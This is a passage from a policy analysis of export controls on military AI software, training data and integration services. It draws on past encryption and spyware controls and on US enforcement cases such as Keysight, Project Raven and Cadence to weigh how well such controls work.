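Faster coding will not shorten every part of the work. In an invented example, connecting a targeting system takes ten months, six for writing and testing code and four for getting access to equipment, trying the system in the field and training staff. If agents make the coding three times as fast, it takes two months and the project takes six. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take four months. NATO's slow introduction of Maven, which already existed when NATO bought it, suggests that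 the work other than coding can take a long time.

An agent may also be unable to get the information it needs. An old gun's control system may have no usable documentation, and its manufacturer may refuse to explain it. Agents also make mistakes, and an error in a program that passes coordinates to artillery can kill the wrong people. Steckler reports that researchers expect accuracy and consistency to remain a problem in high-stakes uses for the foreseeable future. An army would still want experienced people to check the work, though perhaps far fewer of them.

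Agents therefore weaken the case for controlling ordinary programming help more than the case for controlling help from people who know how particular weapons and armies work. They also help most where the main shortage was skilled labour, so a state with a few capable programmers gains more from them than the Pentagon, whose worst delays often have little to do with code.

### Which buyers lack data and integration

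Large military powers mostly have the integration engineers they need. The United States, China and Israel can all build or buy military AI systems at home, and if foreign suppliers refused to sell to them, they would mainly lose access to particular components. China could gain from other countries' combat data, so controls on that data have a clearer purpose than controls on software it can get from its own companies.

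States at war quickly acquire both data and integration capability, because the fighting produces fresh data, users want working systems soon, and the state has a strong reason to bypass its own procedures. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar 2026) describes Russia's effort to build its own AI-guided drones. A control would cause much delay only if it took effect before such a war started.

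The clearest shortages are in rich countries at peace. Britain and Denmark have sought combat data, Germany has sought battle-management software, and Poland has paid for such software. But these countries are US allies, and few people want to deny them the technology. Their search abroad supports the premise that software and data are scarce, but it does not show that controls would stop many dangerous buyers.

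A mid-sized state that wants a targeting system lacks both integration expertise and data, and has no claim to them as an ally. It also isn't fighting a war from which it could collect data. Ukraine's experience suggests that such a state could build something useful in about six years. With an open-weight model and coding agents it would probably need less time, and if Delta's code spread beyond Ukraine's partners it might need much less. If every experienced supplier refused to help, that could still delay the state by a year or more, because it would have to learn from its own mistakes what Palantir's or Delta's engineers already know.

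Buyers with simpler aims need much less. An armed group that wants to hit a parked vehicle can put a guidance module on a cheap drone and do without a headquarters system. A government that wants to watch its own population already holds the most important data in identity records, camera footage and telephone company files. A control on training data would hardly affect it, though it may still need foreign software or engineers to combine these records.

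## What earlier controls on encryption and spyware achieved

Refusing to supply a buyer delays them only if they cannot get something similar elsewhere. Governments have tested this with software twice. The United States tried to keep strong encryption from most foreigners until 2000, and since 2013 several governments have tried to restrict commercial spyware. Companies could send both kinds of software over the internet, and both had lawful uses.

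### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its main users were once armies, spies and diplomats, and the United States put it on the Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles. When companies began building encryption into ordinary programs, they needed an arms licence to sell some of them abroad.

In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a computer can try them all. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, linked about 250 idle computers, tested 100 billion keys an hour and found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. American companies were selling 128-bit encryption at home. To try every 128-bit key, Goldberg's computers would have needed:

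2¹²⁸ ÷ 10¹¹ = 3.4 × 10²⁷ hours, or about 4 × 10²³ years

Because of US export controls, Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with 128-bit encryption in the United States and a version with 40-bit encryption to most of the world.

The control did little to stop people who were willing to give software away. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. Officials did not restrict printed books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program.

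#### Bernstein v. Department of Justice

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. It turned a hash function, a common tool that needed no export licence, into a cipher, which required one. The State Department told him in 1992 that Snuffle was a munition, and he sued in 1995.

A Ninth Circuit appeals court panel ruled for Bernstein two to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that the constitutional right to free speech covers source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. It found that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking) because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

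The majority said much software is not expressive, though people often cite the decision as if it protected all software. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion that September so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code, but it did not decide whether the encryption controls were justified.

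These cases would probably not help Palantir much if the government blocked a sale of Maven, because the company delivers a working system under contract and does not publish the code. A researcher who wanted to post a new method for recognising tanks would have a much better claim.

#### The relaxations of 1996 and 2000

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list in late 1996. Companies could then export 56-bit products, at first only if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. CEPA links this first relaxation to complaints that the controls had "left innocent Internet users abroad less secure" and damaged American competitiveness while showing little sign of achieving their aims.

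The larger change, in January 2000, let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. It also let anyone post encryption source code online after notifying the government.

### Export-grade keys in 2015

Many web servers and browsers kept their support for export-grade encryption long after companies had stopped needing it. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, which worked in five steps:

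1. A browser asks a website for a strongly encrypted connection.
2. An attacker on the network alters the request so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
3. A server that still supports this option sends back a 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the old export rules allowed for this kind of key.
4. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key without having asked for it.
5. The attacker calculates the secret half of the key and can then read or change the traffic.

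The calculation took about seven hours and cost roughly $100 in rented computing time. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker could do the calculation once and reuse the result. About a quarter of the web's encrypted servers, including the one hosting the US National Security Agency's public website, accepted export-grade keys.

Researchers described a related attack, Logjam, two months later. It weakened Diffie-Hellman, a method two computers use to agree on a shared key. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so after a week of preparatory calculation an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute each. Roughly 8 per cent of the most popular secure websites were vulnerable.

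Export controls therefore weakened the security of Americans fifteen years after the government had abandoned the limits. Programmers could have removed the old option, but few had a reason to look for it. A government that required a weaker export version of targeting software might leave a similar problem behind. If the export version were worse at telling a truck from a missile launcher, an army might still be using it many years later, and its mistakes would harm truck drivers.

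### Whom the encryption controls delayed

From about 1995 to 2000, the controls delayed strong encryption for ordinary people and businesses outside North America, who mostly used whatever came with their browser. Intelligence agencies may have gained a great deal from this, but what they read remains secret.

US export controls hardly delayed anyone who went looking for strong encryption. PGP was free, and two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, had written a free full-strength library called SSLeay. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A foreign ministry or a drug trafficker could choose one of these. The controls affected many people, but mostly those the government had no reason to fear, such as foreign shoppers who knew nothing about key lengths and got the 40-bit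 export version.

### The "intrusion software" entry

Spyware secretly gives its user remote access to someone else's phone or computer. In December 2013, after reports that governments had used it against activists, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls to their dual-use list. They defined "intrusion software" as software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program carry out instructions from outside.

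The members controlled the systems and software that a spyware operator uses to create, deliver and direct intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself. If they had, a victim who crossed a border with an infected phone might have been an exporter.

Security researchers objected because they use many of the same techniques. Researchers often prove that a flaw is serious by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An exploit usually defeats a protection and runs instructions supplied from outside, so it can meet the definition. Explaining how to write one could then count as exporting technology.

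The draft US rule of May 2015 made these worries more urgent. BIS proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada, and to refuse licences by default for products that could use zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the manufacturer has a fix. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to send a German manufacturer the details of a working exploit, or to discuss them with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. That year HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of uncertainty about the rules. BIS received more than 260 comments and abandoned the draft.

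In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and excluded ordinary software updates. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024), an Atlantic Council study, attributes these changes to feedback from security researchers. BIS published a new US rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. It lets companies export most of these tools without a licence, but with tighter limits on sales to governments in many countries. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows that someone will use the tool to break into a system without the owner's permission.

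The first version of the spyware entry had the same weakness as the BIS entry on software for analysing satellite imagery, which described a technique that both soldiers and civilians used. The 2017 amendment addressed this by exempting particular lawful activities, without trying to distinguish a researcher's exploit from a spy's on technical grounds. A government controlling data-fusion software could similarly exempt disaster relief, research and safety testing from the start.

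### Hacking Team loses its global licence

Hacking Team, founded in Milan in 2003, sold spyware to many governments, reportedly including those of Ecuador, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. In 2015 a hacker stole and published the company's internal emails and source code. Italy withdrew the company's global export licence the following year, so Hacking Team needed separate approval for each sale outside the European Union.

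The company survived. A Swiss-based investor bought it in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs, and it later launched a product called Dante. In October 2025 the security company Kaspersky reported finding Dante in real attacks, and Memento's chief executive told TechCrunch that a government customer was responsible. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) still listed the firm under its new name in March 2026.

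Losing its licence presumably worsened the firm's decline, but the leak makes it hard to say by how much. The leaked code helped antivirus companies recognise the product, and the leaked emails embarrassed its customers.

### FinFisher's collapse

FinFisher, based in Munich, suffered the heaviest penalty of the three best-known spyware companies. European exporters have needed a licence to sell such software outside the EU since 2015, and the German government has granted none since then, according to *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations*, a 2023 statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that helped bring the case. Yet current versions of FinFisher's FinSpy program kept appearing in Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey.

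Munich prosecutors began investigating in July 2019. According to ECCHR, they had offices searched in Germany and Romania in October 2020 and seized the companies' bank accounts. The group stopped trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022. DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023) reports that prosecutors charged four former executives in May 2023 with illegally selling software to Turkey's secret services. *Germany* (2023), a note on the case by the law firm Duane Morris, adds the allegation that export documents were falsified to hide the destination. No verdict seems to have been reported by December 2026.

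Refusing to grant FinFisher licences did not stop its software from appearing abroad, but seizing its money ended the business less than three years after the investigation began. This was possible because prosecutors could reach the company's offices, managers and bank accounts, and an anonymous programmer who posts code online may have none of these.

### NSO Group after the US listing

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. The United States put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on the Entity List in November 2021 for supplying spyware to foreign governments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List*, 2021).

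The listing restricts NSO's purchases from America but not its sales to Saudi Arabia or Mexico. Israel decides whether to license those sales. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that same month that Israel had cut its list of countries approved for cyber exports from 102 to 37. That cut may have affected NSO's sales more directly than the listing did.

Still, the listing significantly reduced NSO's fortunes, according to Stars and Stripes (2025), which also reported that the Trump administration did not plan to lift it. A separate executive order effectively barred NSO from selling Pegasus to the US government. According to Tech Policy Press, NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024, which suggests that it expected a large benefit from getting off the list.

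By November 2025 a group led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds had reportedly bought NSO, and the company had appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as executive chairman (The Record's *Former Trump official named NSO Group executive chairman*). NSO still appeared to be on the Entity List in June 2026, when a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026) said its behaviour was a good argument for keeping it sanctioned.

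NSO also faces a civil case brought by WhatsApp. In 2025 a US judge ordered NSO to pay $4.4 million, far less than the jury had awarded, and to stop using WhatsApp to spread spyware. NSO has appealed against the findings on liability, the order and the damages (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026). WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking the order, but the judge ruled in October 2026 that WhatsApp had not provided clear and convincing evidence. She said it had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026).

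Pegasus is still in use. In September 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group that examines infected phones, confirmed its first Pegasus infection of the year, on a Serbian activist's device (Starks, 2026, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*). The confirmed and suspected targets identified by October included a university rector and a prosecutor (Otto, 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*).

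### Did the spyware market shrink?

Roberts, Herr and colleagues identified 49 spyware vendors that operated at some time between 1992 and 2023, including eight in Israel, six in Italy and five in India. Their dataset also included the vendors' investors, suppliers, staff and partners, for a total of 435 companies and people in 42 countries. An update by Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025), in *Mythical Beasts*, raised the total to 561 in 46 countries, but only four of the additions were vendors.

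These figures cannot show whether the market shrank, because the dataset keeps companies that have closed and many of the additions were older businesses that the researchers had previously missed. However, 43 of the new entries were established in 2024, and the number of US investors rose from 11 to 31. One American company invested in Candiru in early 2025, more than three years after the United States added Candiru to the Entity List.

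The use of spyware gives a better indication. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers found 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. For the first time, the researchers attributed more of these to spyware vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Part of the increase may be due to better phone security, because attackers now sometimes need three or more flaws where one used to be enough. But the spyware industry would probably not have overtaken government hackers if it had been shrinking.

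Customers also appear to have moved from one country's suppliers to another's. SMEX (2025), a Lebanese digital rights group, found that governments in West Asia and North Africa once favoured Hacking Team, but that Israeli vendors now seem to dominate there. Carnegie Endowment's *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* counted 74 governments that bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 56 bought from companies based in or connected to Israel.

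Skilled people also moved. Former NSO employees helped found two other Israeli vendors, QuaDream and Interionet. Founders in the 2024 dataset had each been involved in 2.2 companies on average. Some experts have worked directly for a foreign government, as former American intelligence staff did in the United Arab Emirates' Project Raven.

Other vendors use resellers to get around controls. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but bought Israeli surveillance technology in 2018 through companies in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, through a chain that included a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. In Mexico, ten intermediaries helped sell Pegasus to government agencies, and some wrote vague contracts that hid what they were selling and who had made it. Roberts and colleagues note that resellers also push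 up prices, which may keep some poorer buyers out.

US measures may have had a stronger effect at first. The US government put Intellexa companies on the Entity List in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions in 2024. Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* reports that the pressure worked for a time but that sanctioned sellers then returned, citing Predator as an example. Charrier and colleagues still describe Intellexa's spyware as extremely capable.

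The controls therefore closed one leading company and weakened two others, but most of the market moved elsewhere. The market might have grown faster without the controls. Nobody has measured how long FinFisher's former customers took to find a replacement, but several competitors already had products ready to sell.

### Public mathematics and maintained products

A good cipher can remain secure for decades after its designer publishes it. The user needs a copy and a computer, and does not have to tell the designer anything. Once copies of PGP were abroad, the US government could not disable them.

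Spyware goes out of date much faster. Apple and Google keep repairing the flaws that Pegasus depends on, so NSO has to find or buy new ones. The customer also needs servers to deliver the software and carry the stolen data. Amnesty International, which has studied NSO's internal documents, says NSO runs this infrastructure, monitors customers' systems and has to work closely with customers to keep Pegasus running. NSO has long denied operating the system or seeing the intelligence its customers gather. In 2025, Amnesty found evidence that Intellexa, another spyware vendor, could remotely access some of its customers' systems.

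A spyware vendor's continuing relationship with its customers gives governments more opportunities to intervene. They can freeze the vendor's assets, deny it American technology or forbid its staff to help a customer. A vendor has perhaps a few dozen customers, all of them governments, whereas millions of people use encryption. But only a government with power over the vendor can use these measures, and a customer can still switch to another vendor.

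Customers have also noticed the risks of depending on a supplier. On 2 December 2026, Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO had had "full access" to what the previous government collected with Pegasus (Starks 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). A few weeks earlier, his government had bought Maven on terms meant to rule out such access.

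### Where the parts of a military AI system belong

The comparison separates the parts of the application layer according to what happens after a supplier stops helping.

| Item | If the supplier stops helping | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Battle-management software | It works at first, then falls behind new sensors, weapons and tactics | Spyware |
| Military fusion platform | Existing connections work, but new ones are difficult | Spyware |
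| General fusion methods and open code | Nothing changes | Encryption |
| Finished training dataset | The buyer can keep using and copying it | Encryption, once it has left |
| Continuing supply of combat data | The buyer's models slowly become outdated | Spyware |

Suppliers usually maintain battle-management software for a small number of customers, so controls on updates and services could matter even after an army has the program. But programs such as Maven should go out of date more slowly than spyware, which phone makers block by fixing the security flaws it uses. An army that lost its supplier might still have a useful system for months or years, depending on how quickly its sensors and enemies changed.

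A customer that also gets the source code, as Ukraine plans for Delta's foreign users, depends less on its supplier. If someone published the code, Delta would become much more like PGP, although each army would still have to connect it to its own guns.

Fusion platforms are harder to classify because they combine published mathematics with engineering that is not public. Many tracking programs use the Kalman filter, a method published in 1960 for estimating an object's position and speed from imperfect measurements. Controlling the method now would be pointless. Controls could still matter for a platform that already reads the data formats of a dozen military radars, because its builder had to obtain those formats and test each connection. But the supplier of a general commercial platform may have thousands of civilian customers, so a control on the whole product would resemble the 2015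 draft rule on intrusion software. Governments would do better to control the military connections and the work of the engineers who build them.

Training data does not closely resemble either encryption or spyware. Labelled footage of camouflaged launchers is usually secret, whereas the mathematics of encryption was public. But a buyer that receives the whole dataset can copy it, train with it repeatedly and pass it on without the seller's help. A control on a finished dataset therefore has to take effect before the seller transfers the first copy. Ukraine avoids this problem at Avengers Labs, where partners cannot download the footage.

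## How breaches involving software, data and services are found and punished

Most software and data never pass through customs, so controls on the application layer depend on exporters obeying the law voluntarily or fearing that officials will eventually discover a breach. US enforcement records show how officials discovered past breaches involving software, technical data and skilled help, and what happened to those responsible.

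### Keysight's disputed classification

Keysight Technologies, a Californian maker of electronic test equipment, sold a program that simulates electronic warfare. Reuters (2021) reported that the State Department described it as software for testing radar equipment "on fixed or mobile platforms". Keysight had itself classified the program as EAR99, a category of items that rarely need an export licence.

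Miller & Chevalier's *Lessons for Exporters from DDTC's ITAR Consent Agreement with Keysight Technologies* reports that in November 2017, the State Department officials responsible for the Munitions List told Keysight that the program might fall under the ITAR and recommended that it ask for a formal ruling. Keysight did so in January 2018 but exported the program eight more times while it waited, to China, Russia, Japan, Israel and Canada. In April the department ruled that the program was directly related to listed electronic-warfare equipment and needed an arms licence. Keysight then reported its past exports, appealed against the ruling and lost.

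The department alleged that Keysight committed 24 violations between December 2015 and April 2018, 15 of them involving China or Russia. In August 2021 the company settled for $6.6 million without admitting or denying the allegations. It was allowed to spend up to $2.5 million of that on improving its compliance. The maximum fine would have been about $28.7 million.

Customers could download a trial version of Keysight's product from its website, according to Torres Law's *ITAR Enforcement Actions in 2021* (2022). Officials could therefore question the product's classification without a tip-off or a search warrant. They could do the same with a fusion platform that a company advertises, but they would be much less likely to notice a targeting module that the company's engineers wrote for a single foreign army.

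### The three Americans of Project Raven

Project Raven began legally. CyberPoint, a Baltimore company, had State Department approval to provide cyber services to the United Arab Emirates, and it staffed the project largely with former US intelligence employees. In late 2015 the Emirati government began moving the work to a local company, DarkMatter, which did not have enough hacking expertise. According to the US Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), DarkMatter got that expertise partly by hiring CyberPoint's American managers at higher pay. They worked in the same building and at the same terminals as before.

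CyberPoint had warned the managers Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke that they would need their own licences, but they went to DarkMatter without licences. Their group broke into phones and computers for the Emirati government and gained access to information from thousands of targets around the world. Baier stayed at DarkMatter until November 2019.

The State Department classified this help as a defence service under the Munitions List category that covers intelligence software. The department has been amending that entry with temporary wording since 2015, but people were still punished under it.

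Disgruntled employees, public interest groups and journalists began to expose Project Raven in 2017, according to *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021). In September 2021 the three men signed deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors would drop the charges after three years if the men complied. They gave up their security clearances and agreed to pay a total of $1.685 million, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*. In 2022 Baier and Adams also accepted three-year bans from business covered by the ITAR.

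Van Grack and Folio consider the agreements extraordinarily lenient. They suggest that prosecutors would have struggled to prove the men knew they were breaking the law, because some of the troubling work had apparently started under CyberPoint's licence and many colleagues had done similar things without charges. They expected harsher treatment in later cases.

Project Raven is the closest precedent for integration services. DarkMatter needed the Americans to do the work, which supports the claim that skilled people are scarce. The law already covered what they did, and the State Department said it would have refused a licence for some of it. Yet Baier worked without a licence for nearly four years. If an American engineer secretly connected a targeting system for the mid-sized state, officials would probably find out only if a colleague talked.

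### Cadence and a university with two names

Cadence Design Systems, based in San Jose, sells software for designing chips. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because it believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer told colleagues the same day that sales to the university would need a licence.

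Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under the alias Central South CAD Center, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. They installed equipment on the university's campus, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's website. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". Some employees also concealed the real customer from Cadence's compliance staff.

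The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) reports 56 violations by Cadence between September 2015 and September 2020, involving products worth $45.3 million. Cadence then stopped selling to Central South CAD Center but let the center transfer its contracts to Phytium, a closely linked Chinese company. That led to two more violations by February 2021.

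In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay a total of more than $140 million, after BIS and the Justice Department each gave it credit for part of what it paid the other. Cadence had not reported itself, and neither agency explained in its announcement how investigators first learned of the sales. Investigators then found plenty of evidence, including emails, a sales presentation and contracts that named the university as the place of work. Cadence had held much of it for years before it stopped the sales.

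The total was about three times the value of what Cadence sold. Suppose that 80 per cent of the sales revenue was profit, because software is cheap to copy. The sales would have earned the company about $36 million:

36 ÷ 140 = 0.26

A company that cared only about money would therefore expect to gain from such sales if it estimated its chance of getting caught at less than about 26 per cent. The calculation leaves out bad publicity and the risk of prison for managers. Still, a fine of this size would deter such a company only if officials found enough of the breaches, and nobody knows what share of illegal software exports they find.

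### Is there a case about AI software?

No published US case from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve an illegal export of AI software or training data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year describes convictions and civil cases mainly over guns, aircraft parts and electronics. The most important software case is the one against Cadence. One man was convicted over analytical equipment, imagers and software, and another over stolen trade secrets. The courts sealed two other sentencings, so the list is not quite complete.

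The lack of cases does not show that nobody is breaking the rules, because few rules mention AI software and cases take a long time. Each case here took more than five years from the first breach to the penalty, so the authorities might not punish an illegal export made in 2025 until the 2030s.

Two other settlements from 2026 involved software or technical data not described as AI. In one, BAE Systems, Inc., the US subsidiary of the British arms company, agreed to pay $36 million over 104 alleged violations, including 38 unauthorised exports of technical data to China (Global Sanctions' *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026)). The company had reported all but one itself, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 million penalty for export violations*.

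The German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for sending Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million of sensors and automotive software. Bosch shipped them from outside the United States, but the foreign direct product rule still applied, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes an unnamed foreign company that seems to be Bosch. The Justice Department decided not to prosecute that company because it had disclosed the violations, cooperated and improved its procedures.

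| Case | What went abroad | How it came to light | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keysight | Electronic-warfare simulation software | Officials questioned its classification | 2015–2018 | $6.6 million |
| Project Raven | Hacking systems and expertise | Employees, campaigners and journalists | 2016–2019 | $1.685 million and temporary bans |
| Cadence | Chip-design software, equipment and designs | Not made public | 2015–2021 | More than $140 million |
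| BAE Systems, Inc. | Technical data and other defence articles | The company reported nearly all of it | 2019–2025 | $36 million |
| Bosch | Sensors and automotive software | The company apparently reported it | 2020–2024 | $36 million |

Large companies with compliance departments and US government customers have strong reasons to report themselves. Small data-labelling firms and freelance engineers have fewer, so the authorities probably miss more of their breaches. None of the penalties recovered what had been transferred. The Chinese university could presumably keep using the software it had already downloaded, at least until it needed a new version or licence key.

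### Six kinds of evasion

Misclassification is often an honest mistake. It was one of the main causes of the 750 alleged violations that RTX, a large American arms company, settled for $200 million in 2024. Most came from an aerospace business RTX had acquired, and RTX disclosed them itself (Export Compliance Daily's *RTX to Pay Record $200M to Settle Alleged Defense Export Control Violations* (2024)). AI products are likely to cause more such mistakes, because a general platform can become military software through a series of small changes.

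Buyers use front companies to hide who they are, as the Chinese university did with its second name. Chip smugglers do the same, but they still have to ship the chips to the real customer, whereas a front company that buys software can pass on a password.

Staff at a foreign subsidiary may deceive the parent company. Keysight bought a Finnish company, Anite, in 2015 and restricted sales to Iran. Anite's staff kept selling test equipment there and hid the sales from Keysight, which later paid $473,157 to settle with OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. At Cadence, subsidiary staff earned commissions for meeting sales targets, which gave them a reason not to ask who the customer was.

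A company can export controlled files through remote access to its ordinary office network. Boeing paid $51 million in 2024 to settle 199 alleged violations, some of which involved three employees at its facilities in China downloading files between 2013 and 2017 (Defense Daily's *Boeing Agrees To $51 Million Settlement To Resolve Export Violations*). A company can search its own records for such downloads, but it will miss controlled files that it has wrongly classified as harmless.

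Hired experts are harder to trace because they can take their experience abroad without taking any files. Van Grack and Folio report that a senior Justice Department official cited Project Raven as an example of policing the transfer of "human knowledge". In that case, CyberPoint's licence gave prosecutors strong evidence from the start that the work needed approval. An engineer who had worked only on a civilian data platform would have no such record.

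People who steal technology don't apply for export licences. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. According to the indictment, Google searched his network activity after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up, and found that he had been uploading files to a personal account for about a year. The network records were essential evidence, but they had not alerted Google while he was copying the files.

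### The Mercor breach

Data can also reach foreign buyers without anyone deciding to export it. On 30 March 2026 the criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor, the company whose specialists write training tasks for AI models. The group said the data included source code, video interviews with experts and personal information. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the stolen data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, without exclusive rights. By comparison, Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day.

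Outsiders do not know how much training data the thieves took. If the files contained a large amount of finished data, a buyer could have got many months of expert work for less than the cost of one day of it, but no published evidence shows that a Chinese laboratory bought any of the data. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared that the breach had exposed its own methods.

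Dagher's proposed ban on data sales to Chinese AI developers would make stolen data more attractive. Security requirements for data vendors might protect the data better than a licence would. Kannegieter wants the government to help these vendors with threat intelligence and testing. He also concludes that controls on chips matter more if rivals can steal data and copy models.

A thief could do even more damage with combat data, since labelled footage might reveal where a country's sensors are and what they miss. The ban on downloads at Avengers Labs protects Ukraine's footage from a careless partner but not from someone who breaks into the platform.

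### What Microsoft could see and switch off

Software that runs on the supplier's computers should be easier to police. Each login and download can leave a record, and the supplier can cut off a customer at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Microsoft's dealings with an Israeli military unit are a better test of this, because the company had to find out what a particular customer was doing.

In May 2025, after criticism from employees and others, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. The journalists relied on leaked documents and interviews with people from Microsoft and Israeli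 intelligence.

Microsoft ordered a second review. It said the investigators used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements and messages, and did not look at the customer's content. The records supported parts of the reporting, such as the amount of storage Israel's defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. The rest of its business with the Israeli military continued.

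By then the recordings had apparently gone. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud service. Moving that much data is easier than it sounds. At 100 gigabits a second, a speed that large data centres can manage, it would take:

6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits a second = 640,000 seconds, or about seven days

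Microsoft took seven weeks from the first article to the announcement. A supplier that wants to keep a customer from leaving with its data must therefore act within days, before it can investigate carefully. But a supplier that acts on every accusation will sometimes cut off an innocent customer, or a hospital that shares the same system.

The case also shows that a supplier may learn little from its own logs about how a customer uses its service. Microsoft knew how much storage the customer was paying for, but could not tell from that amount whether it held phone recordings, satellite pictures or backups. Journalists revealed what the storage was used for, as they had revealed Project Raven and much of what the public knows about NSO Group's customers. Microsoft acted under its own terms of service, and no government had ordered it to stop providing the service.

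Even so, the withdrawal cut the unit off from services it had been using and forced it to rebuild at least part of its system elsewhere, which a fine several years later would not have done. How long the rebuilding took is not public.

### Software on the customer's own machines

Microsoft said in May 2025 that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. Palantir presumably cannot see how Poland uses its closed installation of Maven either. If Polish officers used the system for something the contract forbade, Palantir could find out from a visiting engineer, a request for help or a leak, but not from a log on its own computers. It could respond only after finding out, by withholding updates or renewal keys.

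When governments license the sale, they could also require the supplier to host part of the system, or require the customer to keep usage records that inspectors could examine. A close ally might refuse such terms for a system that holds its war plans. The mid-sized state would have less bargaining power, but it could keep a second copy of its data or use an open-weight model for anything it wanted to hide from inspectors.

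### Comparing detection of chips

Chips are easier to trace because someone can count them, as in the Megaspeed case. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). Even so, Epoch AI assumes that about three-quarters of chip smuggling goes undetected. For rented chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now relies on private companies to do much of the checking. Its November 2026 rule requires data centres, foreign chipmakers and chip exporters to examine who owns their customers, and BIS may penalise countries that tolerate evasion.

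### Can BIS audit a download?

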